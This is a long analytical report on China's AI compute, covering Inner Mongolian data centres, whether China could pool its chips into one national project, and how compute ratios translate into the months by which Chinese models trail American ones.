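Since 2022 a national programme called "East Data, West Computing" has encouraged companies to build data centres in the west and north, where land and electricity are cheap, to serve eastern cities. Inner Mongolia has become one of the programme's main hubs. Its city of Ulanqab has 89 data centres in operation or planned, according to Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026), a Hungarian report that draws on the Financial Times. Industrial electricity there costs less than half as much as in Beijing, and data centres that choose Chinese chips over Nvidia's can get lower taxes and cheaper power and water.

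The government is drafting a much larger plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*. It calls for spending about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a nationwide network of AI data centres, with at least 80% of the technology coming from Chinese suppliers. A network this large could become the basis of a national AI project, but the reported plan does not reserve the chips for one developer.

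Some local governments already offer compute for training. In March 2025, the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's Largest Single Intelligent Computing Cluster Unveiled* (2025) announced that the city's public AI platform had passed 10,000 petaflops and would support companies training and running trillion-parameter models. So at least one public programme aims to do more than sell spare capacity. But its capacity equals only 5,000 to 10,000 H100e, depending on the number format (a calculation), and the city offers it to developers in general.

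None of these programmes is known to have assigned a large share of China's chips to one frontier training run. They influence where companies build, which chips they buy and how cheaply smaller developers can rent them. The state probably has the most control over who gets compute when it licenses imported chips, and in 2026 its licensing gave several competing companies similar numbers of H200s.

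### Horinger and Colossus 2

Huawei's campus in Horinger is one of the few large Chinese sites that outsiders have measured in detail. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* explains Epoch AI's method. Researchers counted the cooling units visible in satellite images and worked out how much heat they could remove, and therefore how much power the chips could draw. They then used Huawei's sales to estimate the mix of chips, arriving at about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs. They roughly checked the power figure against the site's electrical substation and backup generators.

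The campus has grown slowly by American standards. Epoch AI estimates that it had 19,000 H100e in June 2025, 41,000 in May 2026 and 81,000 in August, when a third building opened. A fourth should bring it to about 104,000 around the end of December 2026. Google already had a site of about 80,000 H100e in August 2024, two years before Horinger reached that size.

By then the record was far higher. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Horinger at 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. That implies Colossus 2 has almost 1.2 million H100e.

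Horinger and the VNET campus would be among the easiest large Chinese sites to combine, because both are in Inner Mongolia, roughly 150 kilometres apart, and both probably use mainly Ascend 910Cs. Together they have 204,000 H100e, about 18% of Colossus 2's rated speed, or around 10% after allowing for Huawei's lower efficiency in training (calculations).

### How much of the Z.ai site is running

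In July 2026, Bloomberg reported that Z.ai had finished a one-gigawatt data centre using only Chinese chips. At full power, it would be about six times the size of Horinger. But the report relied on one unnamed person, who said only part of the site was switched on and did not reveal its location, its cost or the maker of its chips. Chang also cited people familiar with the matter, and Z.ai did not respond to her request for comment.

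Z.ai's accounts make a full gigawatt very unlikely. At Horinger's estimated cost of $6.4 billion for 170 megawatts, the computing equipment for a gigawatt works out to about $38 billion. Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) lists capital spending of 391 million yuan (about $58 million) for the half-year, most of it from buying another company. Z.ai had about $600 million in cash and no outstanding capital commitments. If the site is as large as reported, somebody else must have paid for most of it, and Z.ai presumably rents its share.

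The chips would be as hard to find as the money. A gigawatt is calculated to power about 665,000 chips in Horinger's mix. Huawei shipped around 812,000 AI chips to all its customers in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware.

The accounts do support the smaller claim that Z.ai runs inference on more than 100,000 Chinese chips. At Horinger's rate, these would draw about 150 megawatts, or 15% of the new data centre's power if they were all there (a calculation). The part of the site in use could be smaller, because Z.ai reportedly has several clusters, or larger, if the site also holds training chips. No company document gives the share in use. The best estimate from this evidence is that the site is mostly empty and the part in use is at most about as large as Horinger.

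Many Chinese data centres have empty space at the moment because construction has outpaced the supply of chips. The first 120 megawatts of Galaxy, another Inner Mongolian campus, took less than a year to build, and the campus is due to reach 800 megawatts by the end of 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus*. If the government wanted to gather chips in one place, it would have buildings to put them in.

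### Is there a single Chinese national effort?

Most of the evidence for a national effort is about what the state could do. It owns the telecoms companies, licenses chip imports, subsidises Chinese chips and plans to pay for a national network. Much of the new capacity is going up in one region, which would make the sites easier to connect. The government could also pool compute without taking chips from their owners, by telling Chinese chip makers to sell only to one project. Their output in 2026 was about 1.1 million H100e, nearly a third of all the compute in China at the end of the year (a calculation). But about half of Huawei's chips that year were 950PRs, which are poorly suited to training.

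The behaviour of Chinese companies, however, suggests that China has not pooled its compute. They build separate data centres, raise money separately and compete for the same chips. Even Galaxy, the 800-megawatt campus, is for two internet companies. When demand for Kimi K3 exceeded Moonshot's capacity in July, the company stopped accepting new subscribers. If China had pooled its compute, one of its best laboratories would probably not have had to turn customers away.

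A secret project is possible. Epoch AI said in September that its satellite-based survey covered about 44% of the world's AI compute, so it could have missed large sites. But the project would still need chips, and the known supply already falls short of Chinese companies' demand. Withholding several hundred thousand H100e from those companies would be hard to hide from the people who buy and sell these chips.

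China probably had no single national AI effort at the end of 2026, and certainly nothing like the nationalised project in the scenario *AI 2027*. Its compute was spread across competing companies, as in the United States, and the state mostly helped them build it.

### What pooling would cost the companies

A company that gives up its chips loses the customers it serves with them. Z.ai earned 86.5% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from selling access to its models online, which it can't do without inference chips. DeepSeek also has little computing power to spare. Tech Buzz China estimates that DeepSeek's users need 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day. DeepSeek's 16,000 Huawei chips could realistically process 3 to 5 trillion a day running its larger V4 model, or 11 to 17 trillion if they mostly ran the smaller one.

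The government could compensate the owners. At $1.50 to $2 per H100e-hour, renting a million H100e for a year would cost $13 billion to $18 billion, compared with an average of $59 billion a year for the planned network (calculations). The price in China could be higher, since Világgazdaság reports that rents for AI chips are rising there.

Money would not fully compensate a company for giving up the chips it uses to serve customers. Z.ai uses the work its customers bring to decide what its next models should learn. A laboratory that stopped serving users would lose that information as well as revenue, and its customers might not return. Companies would therefore have good reason to resist a permanent pool, or to hand over their worst chips first. They might accept a temporary pool more easily, but developing a leading model takes many months, and their foreign competitors would keep their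 chips during that time.

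## When a smaller pooled total beats a larger scattered one

Pooling takes chips away from paying customers, so it is worthwhile only if the resulting project is large enough to compete. At the end of 2025, China could in theory have matched OpenAI's compute by giving one project about nine-tenths of the chips inside the country. A year later, all the chips in China combined probably came to only half to two-thirds of what OpenAI was using.

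### The break-even rule

Since a project's share of world compute is total share times concentration, China has the larger project when

China's total share × China's concentration > American total share × American concentration

The right-hand side is the share of the largest American project. Dividing both sides by China's total share gives the break-even concentration, which is the fraction of its compute that China has to pool to draw level:

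break-even concentration = rival's project share ÷ own total share

In the earlier example of Countries A and B, B holds 20% of the world's compute and A's largest project has 12%, so B can match that project by pooling 12 ÷ 20 = 60% of its compute. If A's project grows to 24%, B would need 24 ÷ 20 = 120% of its compute, so pooling alone cannot close the gap.

By the same rule, a smaller country that pools all its compute beats a larger rival only if the rival's concentration is lower than the smaller total divided by the larger one. Epoch AI's customs-based estimate gives China about 10% of world compute and the United States 72%, so American concentration would have to be below about 14%. Measured against all chips sold, OpenAI used about 12% of American compute at the end of 2025, so China could have narrowly passed OpenAI by pooling all its compute (calculations).

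Both shares are fractions of the same world total, so the total cancels out when you divide one share by the other. Dividing the H100e counts directly gives the same ratio and avoids the uncertainty about how much compute the world has.

### The argument in *AI 2027*

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which China gathers much of its compute into one national effort and still stays a few months behind the United States. Many readers thought this underestimated China, and the organisation responded in a post called *Why America Wins*.

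The post estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, China 15% and everyone else 10%. It projects that these shares will stay about the same through 2027, mainly because Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies, and export controls made compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies than it would otherwise have been.

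The United States has five times as much compute as China, but its lead is shorter than that ratio suggests. According to the post, this is because both countries divide their chips among many companies and uses, while progress depends on how much a single project has. Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5% to 10%, and DeepSeek barely 1%. In the scenario, China has 15% of world compute and starts pooling it in 2026, bringing 10 percentage points into the national effort. The leading American project meanwhile grows from 10–15% of world compute to 15–20%, because AI companies tend to consolidate, so its lead in compute over the Chinese project is modest.

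The AI Futures Project considers these assumptions generous to China, because the United States enforces its export controls poorly and hardly pools its compute, while China quickly pools almost all of its own. The 10 percentage points China pools are only two-thirds of its 15, however, so it could in principle pool more. But against an American project with 15% to 20% of world compute, China's calculated break-even concentration is 100% to 133%, so even complete pooling could at best produce a tie.

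The detailed numbers come from Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the scenario, and differ from the post's in several places. The break-even figures in the table are calculations.

| | *Why America Wins* | *Compute Forecast* |
|---|---|---|
| China's total share | 15% | 14% in 2024, 12–13% in 2027 |
| Fraction pooled by 2027 | Two-thirds | 90% |
| Chinese project in 2027 | 10% | 12% |
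| Leading American project in 2025 | 10–15% | 5–10% |
| Leading American project in 2027 | 15–20% | 15–20% |
| Break-even in 2025 | 67–100% | 36–71% |
| Break-even in 2027 | 100–133% | 115–154% |

(The last two rows use 14% and 13% for China in the right-hand column.)

The two documents give the same outcome for 2027 but different estimates of how close China was in 2025. The forecast's 5% to 10% counts the compute that AI developers use, while the post's higher range probably reflects Google's whole fleet, much of which serves advertising and cloud customers. The forecast's figure is better for comparing projects, and it implies that a Chinese pool in 2025 would have had a good chance of being the world's largest project. In the scenario, China only starts pooling a year later, and by the time it finishes, the leading American project has grown larger than the pool.

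Dean also counts half of the compute owned in the "rest of the world" as China's, because so much of it is in Malaysia and Singapore. That half works out to about a third of his Chinese total for 2024, and a national effort would have trouble holding on to it.

*Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the forecast almost completely ignores Chinese chip production. In a reply, a defender of the scenario argues that including it would change little before 2027. Huawei's system was about half as cost-efficient as the hardware American companies could buy, and American companies were investing four to five times as much. Epoch AI's later estimate that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 supports this argument. The defender is much less confident about the years after 2030, when China may have its own advanced lithography machines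 and the United States may be short of electricity.

### How the forecast held up

The forecast can now be compared with estimates for the end of 2025. Its figures for the leading lab refer to a training run from July 2025 to February 2026. The two labs' H100e figures in the forecast column and the shares in the last column are calculated.

| End of 2025 | Forecast | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
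| World total | 18 million H100e | 20 million sold |
| Leading lab | 9%, or 1.6 million | 8.7%, or 1.74 million |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 1.5 million | 0.62 million |
| China, including rentals abroad | 13–14% | 13–15% |
| China, without rentals abroad | – | 9–10% |

The forecast was far too high for xAI but, partly by luck, close on the world total and the leading lab. Dean estimated that at the end of 2024 the world had 8.5 million H100e and OpenAI had 460,000. Epoch AI's later estimates imply about 6.7 million and 390,000, so both started lower and grew faster than he expected, and the two errors partly offset each other.

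China's share matches the 15% in *Why America Wins* only if it includes compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. For a national effort, the better number is the 9% to 10% inside the country. The forecast's largest error so far is its prediction that China would begin pooling compute in 2026, since there is little sign that it did.

### The result with current estimates

China had about 1.8 to 2.0 million H100e inside the country at the end of 2025. To match OpenAI's 1.74 million, it would have had to pool 87% to 97% of that. Pooling two-thirds, as in the scenario, would have given its project 1.2 to 1.3 million, slightly more than Anthropic's 1.19 million but well below OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's totals (calculations).

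This result depends more on the amount of smuggling than on anything else about China's chips. The table gives the calculated break-even concentration against each American laboratory at the bottom, middle and top of Epoch AI's 90% interval for smuggled compute.

| Laboratory to match | China has 1.5 million H100e (low smuggling) | 1.9 million (median) | 2.8 million (high smuggling) |
|---|---|---|---|
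| OpenAI | 116% | 92% | 62% |
| Google DeepMind | 106% | 83% | 57% |
| Anthropic | 79% | 63% | 43% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 66% | 52% | 36% |
| SpaceXAI | 41% | 32% | 22% |

At the low end of the estimates, China could not have matched OpenAI even by pooling every chip in the country. At the median, it could have matched OpenAI only by pooling almost all of them. At the high end, pooling two-thirds would have given China 1.87 million H100e and put it in first place.

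China had about 1.2 million H100e from legal imports and its own factories, so it would have needed at least 540,000 smuggled H100e to match OpenAI by pooling all its computing power. That is a little below the median estimate of 660,000, so the chance that China had enough to match OpenAI is slightly better than even if the other figures are right. If China had pooled only two-thirds of its total, it would have needed about 1.4 million smuggled H100e, close to the top of the interval.

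OpenAI's compute is uncertain too. Its 90% interval is 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e, which widens the middle estimate of 92% to a range of 66% to 115%. Combining the extremes for both countries gives 45% to 146%, although both are unlikely to occur together (calculations). Nearly all of that range is far above what any Chinese company is known to control.

### The result for the end of 2026

The break-even concentration rises whenever the rival's largest project grows faster than a country's total. In 2026 the difference in growth rates was large. In May, Epoch AI expected that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have about four times as much compute by the end of the year, which would give OpenAI 7.0 million H100e. If its compute only tripled, in line with its spending, OpenAI would have 5.2 million.

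China would have had about 3.0 million H100e by then from its existing stock and its own factories, or 3.5 million with smuggling at the 2025 rate. Legal imports are harder to estimate. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the American rule on H200s could permit exports of up to one million chips. *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026), published in August by the market research firm TrendForce, found that successful shipments were still highly uncertain and forecast that Chinese suppliers would take nearly 90% of the country's high-end market that year. The table adds these sources of chips one at a time. The last row replaces the million H200s with the three million in McGuire's scenario. All totals and percentages are calculations.

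| China's new compute in 2026 | Total in China | Break-even if OpenAI tripled | Break-even if OpenAI quadrupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese production only | 3.0 million | 173% | 233% |
| Plus smuggling | 3.5 million | 149% | 200% |
| Plus one million H200s | 4.5 million | 116% | 156% |
| Three million H200s instead | 6.5 million | 80% | 108% |

The second row is the most realistic, because few H200s had reached Chinese data centres by November. In that case, China would have had between half and two-thirds as much compute as OpenAI if it had pooled everything. The two would have been equal if OpenAI's compute had only doubled in 2026. With three million H200s, China could have led if OpenAI had grown more slowly than expected, but far fewer arrived.

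A Chinese project could still have been large by the standards of other American laboratories. With two-thirds of 3.5 million H100e, it would have had about 2.3 million, which is at the bottom of the range estimated from Anthropic's spending for the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic has added capacity since then.

China's biggest known sites are growing far too slowly to reverse the trend. Epoch AI projects that Huawei's Horinger data centre will grow from 81,000 H100e to 141,000 by early 2028, an increase of about three-quarters in a year and a half.

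Pooling could become more useful again if China's total share recovers. Europe 2031 assumes that it will reach around 15% by 2031, in line with forthcoming work by the AI Futures Project. That figure measures compute in electrical power, which overstates China's position. Even if China pooled all of its 15%, it would lead only if the largest American project had less than 15% of world compute. OpenAI would have about 14% at the end of 2026 if its compute quadrupled and the world total reached 50 million H100e (a calculation). So even on this forecast, which favours China, pooling would give China the lead only if the largest American project's share stopped growing soon.

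### What the simple comparison leaves out

The results above compare rated compute in China with all the compute OpenAI uses. The table shows how each of four changes to that comparison alone affects the break-even concentration. The baseline for 2025 is the middle estimate, and the baseline for 2026 assumes 3.5 million H100e in China and a quadrupling of OpenAI's compute. All the percentages are calculated.

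| Change to the comparison | End of 2025 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 200% |
| A fifth of China's chips are not yet running | 115% | 250% |
| Huawei's chips do half their rated work | 112% | 258% |
| China can also use 1.03 million H100e abroad | 59% | 154% |
| China only has to match OpenAI's research compute | 46% | 100% |

OpenAI's figure covers chips in operation, while China's covers chips it has acquired. If installation takes one quarter, about a fifth of the chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 were probably not yet installed. The fraction was probably smaller in China, because its stock was growing more slowly and a smaller share of it was new. But ChinaTalk's count of China's compute also includes chips that have burned out. Correcting for both would probably bring the break-even concentration for 2025 to around 100%, meaning China would have needed every working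 chip it had to match OpenAI.

Huawei's chips lose some of their rated speed when many work together. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia's links between chips are more than ten times as fast as the standard connection used with the Ascend 910C. The newer network in Huawei's CloudMatrix system is much better, but it has less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's and weaker software support. A loss of half the rated speed is an assumption, and the real loss depends on the task.

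Compute rented abroad has the opposite effect. If it is included, the scenario's two-thirds concentration would have been enough to pass OpenAI at the end of 2025. But the United States can restrict such rentals, so a project that pooled this compute openly would risk losing it. By the end of 2026, two-thirds would no longer have been enough. Even if Chinese rentals had doubled during the year to about 2 million H100e, the break-even concentration would have been 127% (a calculation), which is more than all the compute available.

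### Customers and research compute

The last row of the table is the most favourable to China. OpenAI used only about half its compute, or 870,000 H100e, for research and training in 2025, and the rest served its users. A state-funded project doesn't need paying customers, so it could have used all its chips for research and training. It could have matched OpenAI's research compute with 46% of the chips in China, and had nearly one and a half times as much with two-thirds of them. In this sense, a smaller pooled total could have beaten a larger scattered one at the end of 2025.

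The pooled project would still have taken compute from other Chinese users. ChinaTalk's demand-side estimate is that training and serving China's models took about 2.8 million H100e, roughly all the compute Chinese companies had at home and abroad. A research project of OpenAI's size would have displaced almost a third of that work, by this report's calculation. If the project had to keep serving those users itself, it would lose much of its advantage in research compute.

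OpenAI could also move compute from customers to research if it thought it was losing a race. It would give up revenue that helps pay for the chips, but Dean forecasts a similar shift at the leading company, with the share of compute that serves customers falling from 33% in 2024 to 13% at the end of 2027 as AI systems take over more of its research. By the end of 2026, China would have needed all 3.5 million of its H100e to match OpenAI's research compute, assuming that OpenAI's compute quadrupled and it still used half for research.

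### Which American laboratory China has to match

A Chinese project has to exceed the largest American one, which at the end of 2025 may have been Google DeepMind's rather than OpenAI's. If Google DeepMind had 2.55 million H100e, the top of its estimated range, the calculated break-even concentration would have been 134%. Because either laboratory could have had the most compute, the larger of the two probably had somewhat more than OpenAI's median estimate, so the true break-even concentration was probably a little above 92%.

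The laboratory with the most compute may not have the best models. In May 2026 Epoch AI judged that DeepMind was behind OpenAI and Anthropic at agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software with little supervision. But DeepMind probably had about a third more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025. A Chinese project with two-thirds of the country's chips would have had as much compute as Anthropic, which was evidently enough to compete with the best.

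Whether China could have used that compute as well as Anthropic did is a separate question. *Why America Wins* argues that Chinese talent would not make up for a shortage of chips. The AI Futures Project says that companies learn each other's methods by reading published papers, using each other's models and hiring each other's staff, so neither country can stay far ahead in ideas. It adds that researchers need compute to test new ideas, and that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on staff.

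The first of these arguments also favors China. If methods spread easily, a Chinese project with as much compute as an American laboratory should be able to build models of similar quality. The spending ratio is weaker evidence about China because it comes from a company that can buy the best chips. A Chinese laboratory that can't get more chips has a stronger reason to spend additional money on researchers who can make better use of the chips it has.

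## How a compute gap becomes a lead in months

A Chinese project that pooled every chip in the country would probably have had half to two-thirds as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2026. If both projects' compute quadrupled every year, the Chinese project would have been 3.5 to 6 months behind. By the same arithmetic, the gap of about seven to one between the two countries' total compute implies a lag of 17 months (calculations). But Chinese models have trailed American ones by only about seven months on average, so a compute ratio alone is not a reliable measure of how far behind a country is.

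### From a ratio to months

Suppose that the leader has *R* times as much compute as the follower, and that both multiply their compute by a factor *g* every year. After *t* years, the follower's compute has grown by a factor of *g*^*t*. The follower reaches the leader's present level when that factor equals *R*:

*g*^*t* = *R*

Taking logarithms of both sides and converting years to months gives the lead time:

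lead in months = 12 × ln *R* ÷ ln *g*

If compute grows fourfold a year, it doubles every six months, so a rival with half the compute is six months behind. A rival with a tenth of the compute is about 3.3 doublings, or 20 months, behind. At a given growth rate, the lead depends only on the ratio between the two, so a lab with 2 million H100 equivalents is as far ahead of one with 1 million as a lab with 20 million is ahead of one with 10 million.

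The table gives the calculated lead in months for three growth rates.

| Compute ratio | Compute quadruples every year | Triples | Doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 7 |
| 2 | 6 | 7.6 | 12 |
| 5 | 14 | 18 | 28 |
| 7 | 17 | 21 | 34 |
| 10 | 20 | 25 | 40 |

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, so the first column fits the recent past. The second column fits 2026 better if OpenAI's compute grew only as fast as its spending.

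Growth in compute may slow further. Epoch AI argued in an older analysis that every tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. A developer can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, and building a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four or five years. If growth slows, the same compute ratio would mean a longer lead, because the follower would take more months to reach the leader's current level.

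### Where the formula can go wrong

The formula assumes that both sides grow at the same rate. When they don't, how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level depends on the leader's growth rate, but how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level depends on its own. China's compute probably grew about 1.8-fold in 2026, from 1.9 to 3.5 million H100e. If OpenAI's compute was quadrupling every year, a pooled Chinese project with half as much compute would have been where OpenAI was six months earlier. Growing at China's slower rate, the project would have needed almost 14 months to reach the level OpenAI was already at (calculations). Most published estimates of China's lag measure how long ago the leader was at China's present level, so they may understate how long China would need to catch up.

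The formula also assumes that both sides get the same results from the same compute. If the follower gets only half as much useful work from each H100e, the effective ratio doubles, which adds six months to the lead at fourfold annual growth. Huawei's chips lose about half of their useful work in training, so a project that relied on them could face this extra delay.

Finally, a compute gap produces a lead only if capability follows compute, and for individual models it often doesn't. Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, along with estimates of the compute used to train some of the models. Based on a calculation from those estimates, xAI used about a hundred times as much compute to train Grok 3 as DeepSeek used for the March 2025 version of V3. Grok 3 scored only about two points higher, 138.7 against 136.5, and the uncertainty ranges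 of the two scores overlap.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Every model at the top of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American. Up to December 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

The exact lag depends on how one measures it, because new models arrive in jumps. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, scored 145.1 in November 2025. OpenAI had released o3, which scored 146.8, about 6.7 months earlier. Google had announced the nearest leading model below Kimi's score, a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro with 144.0, about 7.4 months before Kimi (calculations). Comparing a Chinese model with the next American model above it understates the lag, and comparing it with the next one below overstates it. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line to each country's scores and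 measure the distance between the lines. This avoids both biases, but it can hide a sudden change, such as the arrival of reasoning models in 2024.

The lag is shorter for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Epoch AI found that the best of these have been an average of four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. Its estimate from an earlier period was three months. The leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese, but the comparison also includes American ones, and some Chinese companies keep their best models closed.

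In cyber tasks, the UK AI Security Institute puts the lag at four to seven months. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released about four months earlier, in February. But GLM-5.2 was significantly weaker than the best closed American models. In a test reported by KrASIA, its successor, GLM-5.3, completed 130 attack-development tasks in six hours, while Anthropic's Mythos 5 completed 181 in two hours and 247 in six.

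Some comparisons suggest that Chinese models have almost caught up with American ones. According to Caixin Global (2026), Stanford's AI Index put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) describes a Bloomberg Intelligence report that found a gap of 3% on the LiveBench test in October, down from 15% earlier in the year. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4.

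A gap of a few per cent in test scores isn't enough to tell how many months separate two models. If scores are rising slowly because the best models already solve most of the test, even a small gap can take a long time to close. Only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese, so the two countries don't appear to be at parity.

Rankings also change quickly. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 on an index by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis but had fallen to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). More recently, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on that index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the preceding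 weeks, which slightly lowered the Chinese models' relative scores, so the drop isn't all due to American progress.

The latest estimates of the lead in months have moved less. Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch AI report that puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and suggests that the overall gap could grow to nine months. In June, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Seven months is still a reasonable central estimate, with a plausible range of four to nine months.

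These figures mostly compare publicly available models. In June, the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. When an American laboratory finishes a model months before releasing it, the American lead in finished models is longer than these figures show, unless Chinese laboratories hold their models back for just as long.

### Why the lag isn't 17 months

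Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes, from an American researcher's point of view, the puzzle that American laboratories have far more resources than Chinese ones but their models are not getting further ahead.

The race is between projects rather than countries, but this can't explain why the observed lag is so short, because Chinese compute is also divided among projects. The AI Futures Project estimates that OpenAI had five to ten times as much compute as DeepSeek, which implies a lead of 14 to 20 months under the formula. Counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad reduces the national ratio to about five, but that still implies a lead of 14 months, twice the observed average (calculations).

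Training compute for individual models supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2 Thinking was trained with 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations and GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10²⁵, about 16 times as many, though it labels the GPT-5 estimate speculative. If training compute grows fourfold a year, a 16-fold gap equals two years of growth. Yet Kimi K2 Thinking came within two points of o3 less than seven months after o3's release. Chinese developers must therefore be making up for most of the compute gap in some other way.

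### Research, customers and revenue

One possibility is that a follower puts more of its chips into research. What matters for developing new models is research compute, so the relevant ratio is

research ratio = *R* × leader's research fraction ÷ follower's research fraction

OpenAI used about half of its compute for research in 2025. Suppose a rival had half as much total compute but used 90% of it for research. OpenAI would have only 1.1 times as much research compute, and the rival would be less than a month behind instead of six months. If OpenAI had seven times as much total compute as the rival, the same difference in allocation would cut its lead from 17 months to 12 (calculations).

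A state-funded project with few customers could use a larger fraction of its compute for research, but Chinese companies would find this harder. Moonshot has had to turn away new subscribers, and serving DeepSeek's users could take up most of its Huawei chips. Both companies have less compute than OpenAI, and they don't necessarily have a larger fraction of it left for research.

Chinese AI firms would also have less money for chips if they gave up customers. The six leading firms earn about $10 billion a year from AI, based on Epoch AI's estimate of their revenue relative to OpenAI's and Anthropic's. If they spent all of it on compute, they could rent 600,000 to 800,000 H100e for a year at $1.50 to $2 per H100e-hour (calculations). OpenAI alone planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

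Low prices help Chinese developers attract customers but keep their revenue down. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek V4 cost less to use than OpenAI's comparable GPT-5.4 mini in five of seven tests. Bloomberg Intelligence says China's AI industry may not make a profit until 2030, partly because of a price war.

So moving compute from customers to research may shorten the lag only for a while. The rival in the example above had cut OpenAI's advantage in research compute to a ratio of 1.1. If lost revenue meant that the rival's compute only doubled the next year while OpenAI's quadrupled, the ratio would return to 2.2. A government could prevent this by paying for the chips, but China's would also have to find enough chips to buy.

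### How much compute explains

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate compute from skill. The three researchers, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), collected data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated each model's training compute as six operations per parameter for every token of training data. They then used a regression to explain the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by four things:

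- the compute used to train the model
- when it came out, as a measure of progress that the whole field shares
- which company made it, as a measure of the company's own methods, or "secret sauce"
- whatever the other three don't explain, such as choices specific to one model

Across all the models, compute accounted for 32% of the differences in scores, and company effects for 14% to 18%. Nearly half the variation was specific to individual models. Even within one company, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times more compute to match one at the 90th percentile. By this measure, skill and luck matter at least as much as compute.

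The result is very different for the best models. The researchers compared Meta's Llama 2 70B, the top model in their first period, with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the top model in their last. Compute explained 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's. GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much training compute, an increase far larger than any gain from better methods. The researchers conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead for long without better access to compute.

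The figure of 5,000 is doubtful because it relies on an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ operations for GPT-4.5, eight times Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4, a later model. If GPT-4.5 used much less compute, better methods must explain more of its performance. But when Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without estimates from that source, they still found that compute was the main driver at the frontier.

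The regression gives little evidence that Chinese developers use their compute better than American ones. By its main estimates, Alibaba's Qwen team got about two-thirds as much from a given amount of compute as OpenAI did, and DeepSeek got about a fifth (calculations). But the estimates are too uncertain to show which country has the more skilled developers. The one for OpenAI is too imprecise to distinguish it from an average small developer, and the gap between OpenAI and Qwen grows from 1.5-fold to 24-fold when the sample includes only major developers' larger models.

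DeepSeek's R1, the best-known example of skill making up for a shortage of chips, is weaker evidence that a lab can get by with little compute than many people thought at the time. DeepSeek had bought many chips before the export controls took effect. The AI Futures Project also points out that early reports put R1's training cost at $6 million, while a later analysis put the real cost at about $1.6 billion.

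The study also stops before much of the recent change in how developers train models. It leaves out reasoning models, which use extra compute to work through a problem before they answer. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites SemiAnalysis's estimate that post-training, the training that follows a model's main run, took 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026. Over the same period, the main runs' share would fall from 67% to 7%.

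Post-training gives a developer with few chips another way to improve its models. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributes all the improvement to post-training. DeepSeek did the same with a new version of V4 Flash. DeepSeek says this version beats the preview of its larger V4 Pro on several coding and agent tests. Huawei's chips are better suited to much of this work than to a main training run. But American laboratories can spend far more compute on post-training too, so it may not help Chinese developers for long.

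### When both sides share the same methods

The formula measures how long a follower takes to reach the leader's compute. The follower may need less compute than the leader did to build an equally capable model, because methods improve in the meantime. Mertens and colleagues found that among major developers, the compute needed for a modest MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold over their sample. A follower gets these savings without discovering the methods itself.

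If shared methods make compute *a* times as effective every year, the follower closes the gap at a combined rate of *g* × *a*:

lead in months = 12 × ln *R* ÷ ln(*g* × *a*)

Mertens and colleagues estimate that shared progress made compute 7.5 times as effective between the first and last periods of their sample. The midpoints of these periods are about 20 months apart, so compute became about 3.5 times as effective each year. At that rate, a sevenfold compute advantage gives a lead of nine months instead of 17.

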